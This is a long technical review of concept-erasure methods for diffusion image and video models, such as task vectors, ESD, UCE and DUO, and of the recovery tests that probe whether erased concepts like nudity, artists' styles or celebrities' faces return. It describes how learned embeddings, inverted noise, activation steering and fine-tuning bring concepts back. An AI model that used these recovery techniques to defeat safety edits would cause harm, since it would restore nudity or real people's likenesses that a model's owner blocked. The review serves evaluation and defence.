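On Stable Diffusion, a low α leaves the model able to draw the concept, and a high one damages the model. An owner who tunes α by testing only the concept's name will probably set it too low. Pham and colleagues therefore built a varied set of test inputs with a method they call Diverse Inversion. It searches for word vectors that make the unedited model draw the concept, and it ensures variety by limiting how similar the vectors may be to the concept's name and to each other. When the researchers learned 50 vectors for Van Gogh's style without these limits, the vectors' similarities to his name clustered around zero.

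The final set has 100 vectors, spread evenly over five ranges of similarity to the name. The edited model draws one image for each vector and one for the name itself. The Erasure Score is the highest CLIP similarity between any of these images and the name:

Erasure Score = max CLIP(image, concept's name) over all 101 images

A lower score is better. The score is a maximum because an average could be low even if one input still produced the erased concept. To check whether the edit damaged other concepts, Pham and colleagues measured the average CLIP similarity for six of them, including Picasso's style, garbage trucks and Brad Pitt. They plotted both measures for a range of edit strengths so that a model's owner can choose a compromise between erasing the concept and preserving others.

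They illustrate the effect of α with two concepts. In each case they ran a new search for a word vector after the edit:

| Concept | α | Erasure Score | New search recovered the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.75 | 0.341 | Yes |
| Van Gogh | 2.25 | 0.238 | No |
| French horn | 2.75 | 0.334 | Yes |
| French horn | 4.0 | 0.234 | No |

At the lower strengths, the models no longer drew the concept when asked for it by name, but the search still recovered it. With fewer than five test vectors, a low α was enough to push the score below 0.24, but the new search still recovered Van Gogh's style. With more vectors, reaching the same threshold required a stronger edit, and the new search did not recover the style.

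The evidence in these cases is sample pictures, and it is not clear that 0.24 would be a safe threshold for every concept. The score also uses only one image per vector, so a vector that produces the concept in one image out of five would usually go undetected.

Pham and colleagues also found that, when erasing the French horn, leaving the first three blocks of U-Net layers unedited preserved unrelated concepts better at a given level of erasure. This may be because the term ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² in the first-order formula is a sum over all the weights, so changing a block with a small gradient contributes little to erasing the concept but can still do harm through curvature. The best choice of layers varied between concepts, and for Van Gogh they edited the whole U-Net.

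### How serious are the limits?

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their models safe against future attacks, and that researchers do not yet know exactly when task vectors work. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) has since proved that subtraction can make a nonlinear Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, unlearn one task while it keeps others. The proof covers tasks that sort inputs into two classes by a distinctive pattern, and the tasks to be kept must be irrelevant to the unlearned one or contradict it. A painter's style and the styles of his contemporaries do not fit these conditions well. The guarantee also covers performance on new examples of the tasks, not on inputs that an adversary chooses.

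A more immediate problem is the damage to other concepts. Lu and colleagues used α = 1.75 for all thirteen of their concepts and prompted each edited model for the twelve concepts it was supposed to keep. A classifier recognised them in 60.4 per cent of the task-vector models' images, against 70.4 per cent for ESD-u and 75.0 per cent for UCE. Gradient ascent and STEREO, the two methods that best resisted their prompt searches, did worse, at 52.2 and 52.8 per cent. Task vectors therefore seem to offer a reasonable compromise among the robust methods, but they do a lot of unnecessary damage if an owner only needs to block a name.

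Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable, because α multiplies a vector whose length depends on the fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues trained on 500 images for 200 steps, so their α of 1.75 may make a weaker or stronger edit than the same value would in the original method. There is also no reason to think that one value suits every concept. The choice of strength may partly explain why their search for a new word vector recovered the concept more often than the original study's search did.

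*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) describes a way that may reduce the damage. The method removes from a task vector whatever that vector shares with the vectors for other tasks, and subtracts only the rest. In an experiment on toxic text from language models, accuracy on control tasks fell more slowly as α increased when more vectors were used to identify the shared part. So some of the damage seems to come from changes that fine-tuning makes regardless of the task. The method might also help with image models, but erasing many concepts would still mean subtracting many vectors, which Pham and colleagues expect to harm the model considerably.

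The last limit Pham and colleagues discuss is that the strength setting, α, depends on the 100 vectors. Like conditional safety, the Erasure Score measures the worst result on a fixed list. They reply that the list determines only α and the choice of layers. This is a fair defence, because adversarial training can adjust millions of weights to the particular prompts on its list, whereas a single strength and a few blocks of layers leave little room to fit 100 vectors one by one.

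The list can still be misleading, as the test with fewer than five vectors showed. Its vectors also come from the unedited model, while an adversary would search the edited one. Pham and colleagues rely on earlier findings that adversarial prompts often work in both models, but a vector that works only after the edit would not be on the list. A fresh search on the edited model, which they ran, is therefore essential to the method.

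### In what sense is the edit unconditional?

Researchers compute the edit without a prompt, although half of the 30 training pictures came from prompts that named the object or artist. These names help define what to erase but do not tie the edit to a prompt.

Subtracting a task vector also aims to make the concept unlikely when the model generates without text. The first-order argument supports this aim most directly, because subtraction raises the error under the empty prompt. In the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues list two ways in which erasure may work: "reducing the unconditional likelihood" of a concept and interfering with guidance. To tell them apart, they made the edits gradually stronger and watched what replaced the concept when a prompt named it. Task-vector models often settled on one consistent substitute, while ESD models gave more varied pictures, closer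 to what a model generates without a prompt. They read this as a sign that task vectors make the concept itself less likely, but warn that the test can mislead. The evidence is also indirect, because the pictures came from prompts.

The digit experiment gives limited support for worst-case safety. On Stable Diffusion, the only support comes from searches that failed or rarely succeeded. Later tests in which task-vector models completed partly hidden pictures show that low risk from text does not guarantee low risk from every input.

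Subtraction may also fail to remove what the model has learned. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks trained on logical clauses, in which researchers can see how the weights encode each clause. A task-vector edit barely changed the encoding of the erased clause, leaving it at a cosine distance of at most 0.007 from the original. Further training brought the clause back in a median of five passes through the data when it used examples of that clause, and six when it used only other examples. The study also tested PPD, which trains a new student network from random weights. The student's encoding was almost entirely different from the original, and when further training used only other examples, the clause failed to return within 60 passes in 94 per cent of runs. Stable Diffusion is far larger and may behave differently, but a task-vector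 edit starts from the full original weights there too, and adding α · τ back restores them exactly.

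## What recovery tests show, and what they cannot show

Someone who has only the edited weights cannot add the task vector back, but may find another way to make the model produce the concept. Recovery tests measure how easily this can be done. Lu and colleagues applied several tests to the same edited models to distinguish two ways an edit can make a concept disappear.

### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

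Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt steers image generation. The name "Van Gogh" now steers the model toward other images, but paintings in his style are as probable under the model as before. Destruction-based removal makes those paintings less probable even without a prompt, and leaves guidance intact. In the guidance formula, avoidance changes the term ∇ log p(c | x) and removal changes ∇ log p(x).

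The two models of erasure lead to different predictions. If an edit has only redirected the prompt, a half-formed Van Gogh should still develop into a finished one. If the edit has made the style less likely, the half-formed picture should drift towards something else. However, none of the tests measures p(x) directly, and a change to shared weights will usually affect both terms. Lu and colleagues accept that the division is not absolute, and avoidance and removal are probably best treated as two ends of a scale.

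### Seven edits under six tests

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods (UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent) on their 13 concepts, generating more than 100,000 images.

Two of the tests change the text input. One can replace a word's embedding with any vector, while the other can change only the words of the prompt. Two more give the edited model part of a picture. In one, the model fills in the masked centre of an image of the concept, and in the other, it finishes a generation after the original model has run the first few of 50 steps. The last two intervene during generation, either by adding more random noise than usual or by using a separate classifier, trained to recognise the concept, to push the partly generated image towards it.

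The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column is the accuracy on concepts that the edit should have kept.

| Edit | New word vector | Adversarial prompt | Half-finished image (5 steps) | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 71.3 |
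| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-x do badly on every recovery test and fit the avoidance model well. UCE's recovery rate with a new word vector is close to the 78 per cent that the unedited model scores when a prompt names the concept. Gradient ascent fits the removal model best, since its recovery rate stays below 7 per cent on every test.

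The methods in between rank differently depending on the test. Against adversarial prompts, RECE looks almost as robust as gradient ascent, but searching for a new word vector brings the concept back in 58.2 per cent of its images. Task vectors and STEREO are nearly tied on the word-vector test. Under classifier guidance, the task-vector models produce the concept five times as often as the STEREO models and nearly as often as the RECE models. When Lu and colleagues combined classifier guidance with extra noise, the recovery rate was 35.1 per cent for task vectors, 36.7 per cent for RECE and 20.3 per cent for STEREO.

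This matters for the claim that task vectors erase concepts unconditionally. The edit makes a concept hard to recover through text, which is what Pham and colleagues tested, but the concept is still fairly easy to recover by steering the image directly. Lowering the concept's likelihood under the empty prompt should have protected against both kinds of recovery.

The table omits ESD-u because its figures for two columns are not available. A new word vector recovered the concept in 31.8 per cent of ESD-u's images, about half the rate for ESD-x. With extra noise the rate was 27.7 per cent, against 30.7 per cent for ESD-x, so most of ESD-u's advantage disappears when the test doesn't work through the text.

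Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods make a model avoid a concept without removing it. That seems right for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. For task vectors the evidence is mixed, and the weight each column deserves depends on how much of the concept the test itself supplied.

### How much a test can bring with it

A recovery is evidence that the edited model kept the concept only to the extent that a model without the concept would have failed the same test. Write K for "the model kept the concept". By Bayes' rule,

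odds of K after a recovery = odds of K before · P(recovery | K) / P(recovery | not K)

Suppose a concept is equally likely to be still there or gone, and a recovery test succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it is still there. If the test would also succeed 80 per cent of the time when the concept is gone, a recovery raises the probability that the concept is still there only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the test would succeed just 5 per cent of the time when the concept is gone, a recovery raises that probability to 95 per cent.

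Testers can estimate P(recovery | K) by running the test on the unedited model. P(recovery | not K) is harder to estimate because it requires a model that never learned the concept, and training a second Stable Diffusion on data without churches is expensive. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a network with random weights, a direction or vector taken from the wrong concept, or another edited model that resists the test.

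A test can supply, roughly, no more information than it is free to choose. Three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary carry about 47 bits. A word vector has 768 numbers, or up to 12,288 bits if each takes 16 bits. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image the model makes from it. A search over starting noise could therefore, in principle, specify the whole picture, whereas three ordinary words cannot describe a face the model has never learned to draw.

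An owner who only wants to know whether users can obtain the concept does not need to know where the information came from. If a learned vector makes the edited model draw a singer's face, the edit has not erased the face unconditionally. But a user who already has pictures of the singer, and the skill to search for such a vector, gains less from the model than one who only types a name.

### Partial pictures

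A masked image already contains much of the concept, so all seven edits got similar scores when the classifier evaluated the whole image. Scoring only the filled area still can't rule out that the model copied a pattern of brushstrokes from the unmasked part.

The test with half-finished images is more informative. The original model still contributes to the result, because its first five steps fix much of the layout. But models edited with task vectors, STEREO or gradient ascent started from the same kind of images and produced the concept in at most 3.2 per cent of cases. These robust edits serve as controls for weak ones such as UCE. Since five steps from the original model don't guarantee recovery, UCE's 42.7 per cent must depend a good deal on what UCE left in the network.

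The outcome depends on how many of the steps the original model does. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues had used this kind of handover earlier, in *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024). When the original model did the first quarter of the steps, an ESD-x model with Van Gogh erased completed a *Starry Night* in his style. A model with nudity erased by another method did not bring it back. Each result is a single example. Every edit would fail if the original model did all of the steps, so a result for one handover point means little. Sharma and colleagues sensibly vary the share and measure how quickly the concept returns.

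### Extra noise

The noise test gives the model the least information about the erased concept of all the tests, because random noise contains nothing about churches or Van Gogh. Lu and colleagues kept the original prompt and did not have to optimise anything. For "church", extra noise recovered the concept from some models on which both text searches had failed.

With a sampler that adds no noise after the start, the edited models almost never produced the concept. With ordinary samplers that add a normal amount of noise at each step, ESD-u models produced it in about 13 per cent of images, UCE models in about 17 and ESD-x models in about 20. Raising the noise above normal levels increased the rate to 27.7 per cent for ESD-u and 30.7 for ESD-x, but only to 21.9 for UCE. Most of UCE's figure in the table therefore comes from switching to a common type of sampler. For an owner, this is arguably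 more worrying than the effect of extra noise, because a low score for the concept's own name can depend on a sampler setting that any user can change.

The test also used six noise levels. If each of six independent images has a 5 per cent chance of showing the concept, the chance that at least one will is 26 per cent. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a noise test with a single image per prompt and recovered the concept in 4 per cent of cases. The two results are not directly comparable, because they used partly different edits and concepts and left out prompts on which the edit had already failed. But the number of attempts probably explains part of the difference.

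Lu and colleagues add a proof sketch that noise gives the erased concept a positive probability. They assume that some trace of the concept remains, but a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives practically every picture a positive probability without any such trace, even if the network has learned nothing. The evidence therefore comes from the measured rates rather than the proof sketch.

### Learned embeddings

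Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared text prompts, learned embeddings and chosen starting noise on the same edited models. They erased ten everyday classes, such as cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. The figures are the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
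|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

Receler's adversarial training works against the kind of input it was designed for. It helps less when the search has access to the edited model and can use any vector, although Receler's 56.0 per cent is still well below the roughly 90 per cent for the other two.

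A learned embedding can make a frozen model produce something it was never trained on. People use this technique to make an image model draw a particular object, such as their own pet, from a few photographs. The model never learned that pet, but it did learn fur, ears and dogs, and the vector specifies a combination of them. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a recovery test for video models, uses the same technique, keeping all the weights frozen and learning only a few word vectors. It goes too far in arguing that, since nothing in the network changes, whatever comes back must already have been in it.

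A learned embedding can show that the model still has the features that make up a concept and can combine them, but not that it kept the concept itself. The two are nearly the same for a general concept such as "church", though they may be quite different for one person's face.

The results for gradient ascent suggest that the search itself can add only a limited amount to a network. Lu and colleagues ran the same search on all seven edits, and for gradient ascent it succeeded in 0.6 per cent of cases. If optimising a vector were enough to teach any network to generate a church, the search should have worked there too. The 71.2 per cent success rate for UCE is therefore strong evidence that UCE leaves the concept in place. A better control would be to search an edited model for an object that was absent from the original model's training data. A tester could then compare how fast the two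 searches succeed and how well their vectors work in new scenes.

### Video models

In the video tests, Xie and colleagues learned their vectors from clips generated by the unedited model. They tried three ways of suppressing a concept. NegPrompt uses a negative prompt, SAFREE steers the model during generation, and T2VUnlearning changes the weights. The table shows the percentage of frames or videos that a detector flagged for nudity, before and after the search for vectors:

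| Model | Unedited | NegPrompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

NegPrompt and SAFREE don't change the model's weights, so the concept is certainly still in the model, and the high recovery rates mainly confirm that the test works. Only T2VUnlearning could have removed anything, and its results range from a rise of about one point on CogVideoX-5B to more than 12 points on Wan2.2. Xie and colleagues conclude that every method leaves measurable residual capacity, but the evidence for this on CogVideoX-5B is weak. After T2VUnlearning, the search also failed to bring back garbage trucks or chain saws from the smaller CogVideoX model. On the larger one, similarity to Donald Trump's real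 face fell from 0.12 to about zero after the search.

Some of the vectors also worked on models other than the one they were learned on. A vector learned on the T2VUnlearning version of CogVideoX-2B raised the nudity rate under NegPrompt from 42.8 to 60.0 per cent. But vectors from the CogVideoX models did not transfer to Wan2.2, which belongs to a different model family, and produced less nudity there than the plain prompts had. A vector that works only with the network it was learned on is unlikely to contain a complete description of the concept, so this is modest evidence that the network contributes much of the recovered content.

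In video, a concept can also return partway through a clip. Xie and colleagues scored each frame separately and found that, after the search, parachutes suppressed with NegPrompt or SAFREE flickered in and out, with peaks at frames 3, 9 and 11 of 17. Checking only the first frame or averaging over the clip could miss this. They also report that nudity scores rise gradually during a clip. For NegPrompt on the smaller CogVideoX model, the scores vary by only about 0.01 around an average of 0.26, so any rise there is small.

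### Starting noise taken from a picture

The highest recovery rates come from tests that start with a picture of the concept, run the sampler backwards to find the noise that corresponds to it, and let the edited model generate from that noise. Weng and colleagues did this with an empty prompt, so the test used no text. The erased object returned in 92.9 per cent of images for ESD, 94.9 per cent for UCE and 94.4 per cent for Receler. When the prompt named the object, the rate was lower but still above 50 per cent for all three. This suggests that the name now pushes the picture away from the object while the empty prompt does not, which fits the avoidance model.

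But rates above 90 per cent are close to what one should expect whatever the network has learned. Consider a useless network whose noise prediction is always zero. Running the sampler backwards then only shrinks the picture by a constant factor, so the "starting noise" is a faint copy of the picture:

x_T = √a_T · x₀

Generation enlarges the copy again and returns the original exactly. This network has learned nothing, but its recovery rate is 100 per cent. A real network is more complicated, but running the same process backwards and then forwards still tends to return the input. Xiang and colleagues encountered the same problem with the randomly initialised network mentioned earlier.

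Weng and colleagues say themselves that such noise preserves information about the concept, and their proposed defence demonstrates it. At one step of the generation, the defence replaces the region where the object is forming with fresh random noise. The weights stay the same and the prompt stays empty, but recovery falls to 35.1 per cent for ESD, 42.2 for Receler and 54.4 for UCE. Much of the original recovery must therefore have come from the noise that the test supplied. (The defence would probably also remove the object from an unedited model's picture, so it does not make the erasure itself more complete.)

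In another version of the test, Weng and colleagues found the starting noise with the original model and generated the image with the edited one. Recovery was 57.3 per cent for ESD, 79.0 for Receler and 95.2 for UCE. This version is more informative about the edit, because generation now reverses the search for the noise only if the two networks make similar predictions. The 95.2 per cent suggests that UCE barely changes what the network predicts under the empty prompt, as one would expect from an edit to the matrices that process the text.

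The useless network would fail the likelihood check that Rusanovsky and colleagues apply to starting noise. For a vector z of n numbers, the negative logarithm of its probability density is

½ · ‖z‖² + (n/2) · log 2π

The faint copy in the example is much too short to pass for random noise. For noise found with a real edited model, Rusanovsky and colleagues compared two distances:

d = distance from the erased concept's noise to random noise / distance from ordinary photographs' noise to random noise

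A large d would mean that the edit had pushed the concept into unlikely regions while leaving other pictures alone. In the study's invented example of successful erasure, d is 43. The highest value for any of the nine real methods was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, and many values were close to that of the unedited model. Using the unedited model as a control is a strength of the study, because it shows that these edits hardly changed how far the concept's starting noise lies from random noise.

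Recovering an erased image from noise found by running the sampler backwards doesn't show that a random draw would ever land on that noise. In the example of a model with nudity erased, the noise had an average negative log-likelihood of about 24,400 for the erased images and 24,900 for ordinary photographs, compared with about 23,250 for truly random noise, which has a standard deviation of 91. The erased images' noise is about 12 standard deviations from what the sampler would draw, and the photographs' noise about 18. The erased images' noise looks ordinary only when compared with other noise found by running the sampler backwards.

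Rusanovsky and colleagues also reached nearly identical copies of one Van Gogh from many different starting points, beginning with unrelated images. They take this as a sign that complete erasure may be intractable. It could equally mean that the search is powerful enough to reach almost any picture from almost anywhere, in which case the result reflects the power of the search more than the model's knowledge of Van Gogh. Running the search on a network with random weights would help to decide between these readings.

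### Adding the concept back inside the network

Shi and colleagues published a test in November 2026 that adds a signal to the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers during generation, and leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. To find the signal, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared the original model's features for pairs of prompts such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, kept 30 features whose response had weakened after the edit, and added the original model's values for these features to the edited model. They used the same signal for every test prompt, and the test scenes were new.

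Shi and colleagues paired 13 concepts with six erasure methods and could test 67 of the 78 combinations. They recovered the erased concept in 40 of them, including 26 of the 28 combinations with objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 with artists' styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The count of 40 is generous, because they tried two rules for choosing the layers and counted a combination if either rule worked. They recovered the concept in 22 combinations with one rule and 37 with the other.

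The controls are the best part of the study. Under the more successful rule, the share of images with the concept was:

| Signal added to the edited model | Share of images with the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random features of the same strength | 2% |
| Features of a different concept | 4% |
| Features of the erased concept | 40% |
| (Unedited model, for comparison) | 89% |

A cat therefore appears only if the signal is about cats. A strong disturbance is not enough, and neither is a meaningful signal about something else.

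The signal may still have supplied the cat. Shi and colleagues say that the signal carries information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They leave open whether the network kept the concept or assembled it from what the test supplied. There is a good argument that the network kept it. The test adds the same vector at every location in the image, so the vector cannot contain the outline of a truck. Something in the edited network has to turn it into wheels and a cab. Five of the six methods also leave the network unchanged outside its cross-attention layers.

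However, part of an object can be enough to trigger a detector. Some images showed cat fur without a cat. In four combinations with bicycles, repeated bicycle frames crowded out the person specified in the prompt. A uniform signal could plausibly produce a texture or a repeated part with little contribution from the network.

Recovery was also weaker in a stricter test. With UCE and cats, the exploratory experiment had recovered the concept in 76 per cent of images. When Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images, the detector found cats in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 for random features. This effect is much smaller, but it is unlikely to be chance. Human raters reported a higher rate, judging that 10 of 20 images showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image model, found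 the erased dog breed in 11 of 48 images with the real signal and 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the firm evidence about recovery still concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Tests that change the weights

A test that retrains the edited model can give it more information about the erased concept than any of the other tests. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested six erasure methods in two ways, by reversing the direction of the edit in the weights and by fine-tuning on a few reference images of the concept. Small changes to the weights often restored the concept.

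People also use fine-tuning on a few reference images to teach models new subjects, so recovering a concept this way doesn't by itself show that the edit left any of it behind. If the edited model regains the concept much faster than a model that never had it would learn it, that suggests some of it remained. Another control is to leave the concept out of the new training data. In the small logical networks described in the previous section, the erased clause came back after training only on other clauses, so the new examples could not have supplied it.

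### When nothing comes back

Xie and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both warn that a failed recovery doesn't prove removal. How much a failure says depends on how often the test succeeds when the concept is certainly there:

odds of K after a failure = odds of K before · P(failure | K) / P(failure | not K)

Suppose a test detects a retained concept 30 per cent of the time and never detects an erased one. Starting from even odds, one failure lowers the probability that the concept remains only to 41 per cent. Five failures in independent tests would lower it to 14 per cent. But tests that all work through the text are not independent, because one edit can block them all, so there is good reason to combine different kinds of test.

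The video experiments include SAFREE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so everything the model had learned about objects is still there. The unedited model's frames passed the object classifier 56.2 per cent of the time. SAFREE reduced this to 14.5 per cent, and the search for new vectors raised it only to 19.5 per cent. The search therefore failed to recover most of what was still in the model. T2VUnlearning scored 10.3 per cent after the same search, but this does not show that its weights no longer contain the objects.

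A weak search can also make an edit look better than it is. On the smaller CogVideoX model, a search over prompts raised the nudity rate after T2VUnlearning from 19.6 to 20.5 per cent. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the edit was robust, but the search for word vectors raised the rate to 28.9 per cent. The sparse features recovered almost nothing of the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but Shi and colleagues brought back their brushwork by adding the full average difference between prompts with and without the style.

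An edit can also stop a model from producing a concept by damaging the model generally. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the methods' ranking by accuracy on unrelated concepts is nearly the reverse of their ranking by resistance to new word vectors. General damage cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent kept about two thirds of the unedited model's accuracy on unrelated concepts but less than a hundredth on the erased one. Damage could still explain part of the gap between methods, since a new word vector may be harder to find in a network that draws everything less well. Researchers could measure this by running the same search for a concept the edit was supposed to keep. If the search often fails there too, its failure on the erased concept is weak evidence of erasure.

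## Training on images and under the empty prompt

Most of the edits in those tests started from the concept's name. A picture specifies a concept more fully than a word does, so several groups have trained on pictures of the concept, with or without its name. A task vector combines learning from pictures with training under the empty prompt, and these experiments also help to separate the two.

### Pairs of unsafe and safe images

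Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, point out that a model trained simply to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could forget women and forests as well as nudity. Their method, DUO, therefore pairs each unsafe picture with a safe version. To make it, they add noise to the unsafe picture until only its coarse features remain, then have the model remove the noise guided by a harmless description. Generating a new picture from a reworded prompt works less well, because the woman and the forest often change too.

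The training borrows a technique from language models, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse output. Write E(x) for the original network's squared error when it predicts the noise in picture x, and E′(x) for the edited network's. With x⁺ as the safe picture and x⁻ as the unsafe one, the loss is

m = [E(x⁺) − E′(x⁺)] + [E′(x⁻) − E(x⁻)]

loss = −log σ(β · m)

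where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). (The printed formula has a plus sign where this one has the equivalent of a minus, but the explanation below it in the paper matches this version.) The margin m grows as the edited network gets better at denoising the safe picture and worse at denoising the unsafe one.

Each training step moves the weights along

σ(−β · m) · [∇E′(x⁻) − ∇E′(x⁺)]

The two gradients are similar for whatever the two pictures share, so they largely cancel there, and what remains comes mainly from the nudity. The factor in front starts at one half and falls to about 0.02 when β · m reaches 4, so training slows down once the network clearly favours the safe picture. Plain gradient ascent has no such slowdown. Park and colleagues found that the images degraded when β was close to zero, where the factor stays near one half. They add a penalty on changes to the network's prediction for pure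 noise, which protects the first step of every generation.

This loss contains no prompt, and DUO leaves the cross-attention layers alone. When Park and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edited model produced none nearly 90 per cent of the time in their main recovery tests, and the FID hardly changed (from 13.52 to 13.59 at β = 250). About 64 pairs were enough. Violence was harder to erase, and they had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a separate edit for each and merge the four. The stronger of two settings raised the FID to 18.28.

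DUO's developers acknowledge that it may damage harmless concepts that look very similar to the erased one, and that new attacks may still succeed, so they recommend combining it with other safeguards. In a test that used a newly learned word vector, the edited model often produced completely corrupted images. That may be acceptable to the model's owner, since ordinary users don't search for such vectors, but corrupted images provide little evidence about whether the concept is gone.

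Shin and colleagues class DUO as image-level unlearning, in contrast to prompt-based methods such as ESD. All of their recovery tests worked through the text input, and in their guidance experiment a DUO model still responded to an embedding learned from unsafe images. Training on images had evidently not removed every route from text to the concept.

### Pictures as extra prompts

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Co-Erasing, which keeps ESD's loss and adds images to the prompt. The unedited model first generates up to 200 images of the concept. During training, an extra cross-attention branch feeds one of these images to the network alongside the concept's name. The branch is removed after training, so the edited model takes only text.

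Training on pictures as well as the word made erased concepts considerably harder to recover. When the concept was nudity, a prompt search recovered it in 76 per cent of cases after training on the word alone and 33 per cent after training on both, but the FID rose from 17.3 to 23.0. Adding a filter that picks out the parts of each picture related to the word lowered the recovery rate to 17 per cent and the FID to 18.8. Adding more words to the prompt helped much less, and the benefit soon levelled off.

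A picture of a gun contains more than a gun, so training on it can damage other concepts, which is the weakness DUO's pairs are meant to avoid. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns with several methods and measured how well each edited model still drew cameras. The unedited model scored 93 per cent, UCE 87 and Co-Erasing only 40. UCE and Co-Erasing had almost the same FID (35.6 and 35.9), so the usual check for collateral damage would not have revealed the difference. Their own method, TICoE, which blends many descriptions of the concept and processes the pictures at several scales, kept the camera score at 92 per cent. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) instead uses safe pictures as well as unsafe ones, to give the network a target to move towards.

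Co-Erasing and TICoE both train on images, but their losses constrain only the network's conditional prediction, so neither method trains the empty-prompt prediction away from the concept.

### How VisualErase works

VisualErase, whose results for Taylor Swift and Van Gogh came up earlier, also trains on pairs, but it specifies exactly which picture the network should produce instead of the original. It has four steps.

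Xiang and colleagues build each pair by editing a source picture s, which shows the concept, into a counterpart r, which does not. For Van Gogh, they turned 100 paintings into realistic scenes with the same layout, making ten versions of each. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50 pictures with that of an invented person and restored every pixel outside the face. For nudity, they added clothing to 109 pictures. They also tried a commercial image service for Swift, but it refused the requests, and the pictures it made from descriptions alone differed in pose and background.

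**Deriving the target.** The next step mixes the source with noise in the usual way:

sₜ = √aₜ · s + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

If the network predicts the noise ε̂, it implicitly estimates that the clean picture is

(sₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Setting this estimate equal to the counterpart r and solving for ε̂ gives the prediction that leads from the noised source to the counterpart:

target = (sₜ − √aₜ · r) / √(1 − aₜ)

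Substituting the formula for sₜ makes the target easier to interpret:

target = ε + √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · (s − r)

The target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the network learns to remove the concept as if it were noise. Where the pictures agree, such as outside the singer's face, the target is the true noise and the training is ordinary denoising. The multiple is about 10 when aₜ is 0.99 and about 0.1 when aₜ is 0.01, so the redirection is strong in nearly finished pictures and weak in very noisy ones.

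**Training under both prompts.** The same target applies to two predictions, one under the source picture's prompt c and one under the empty prompt:

L(prompt) = ‖ε′(sₜ, c) − target‖²

L(empty) = ‖ε′(sₜ, ∅) − target‖²

**Retaining other behaviour.** A last term holds the edited network to the original one's predictions on noised counterparts rₜ:

L(retain) = ‖ε′(rₜ, k) − ε(rₜ, k)‖²

where k is either c or the empty prompt, chosen at random. The total loss is half of L(prompt), half of L(empty) and all of L(retain). The counterparts suit this purpose because they contain everything in the source pictures except the concept. For Van Gogh, training took 14 minutes on one GPU, against 30 for STEREO, not counting the time to prepare the pictures.

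### Which prediction has to change

Xiang and colleagues then removed parts of the loss and repeated the erasure of Van Gogh. All versions used the same pairs, the same target and the same layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompt used in training. They ran the text-free test on each version:

| Training | Text-free recovery rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 76% | 14.0 |
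| Source prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both prompts | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both prompts and retention | 0% | 14.7 |

Training under the source prompt alone had almost no effect on this test. The fall from 76 to 66 per cent is a difference of five pictures out of 50, which could be chance. The network had seen pictures of the style and learned what to draw instead, but only when the prompt was present. So learning from pictures doesn't by itself make an edit unconditional. Co-Erasing and TICoE probably wouldn't do much better on this test, since their losses have the same gap.

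A change under one prompt can spread to others through the shared weights, and the Eiffel Tower experiment showed some of this spreading. Here, however, very little of the change reached the empty prompt, even though all of the attention layers were trainable.

Nearly all of the improvement came from training under the empty prompt. Adding the source prompt lowered the rate only from 2 per cent to 0, a difference of one picture. The text-free test generates images with the empty prompt, so it depends only on the empty-prompt prediction and can't show whether training under the source prompt is needed for other purposes.

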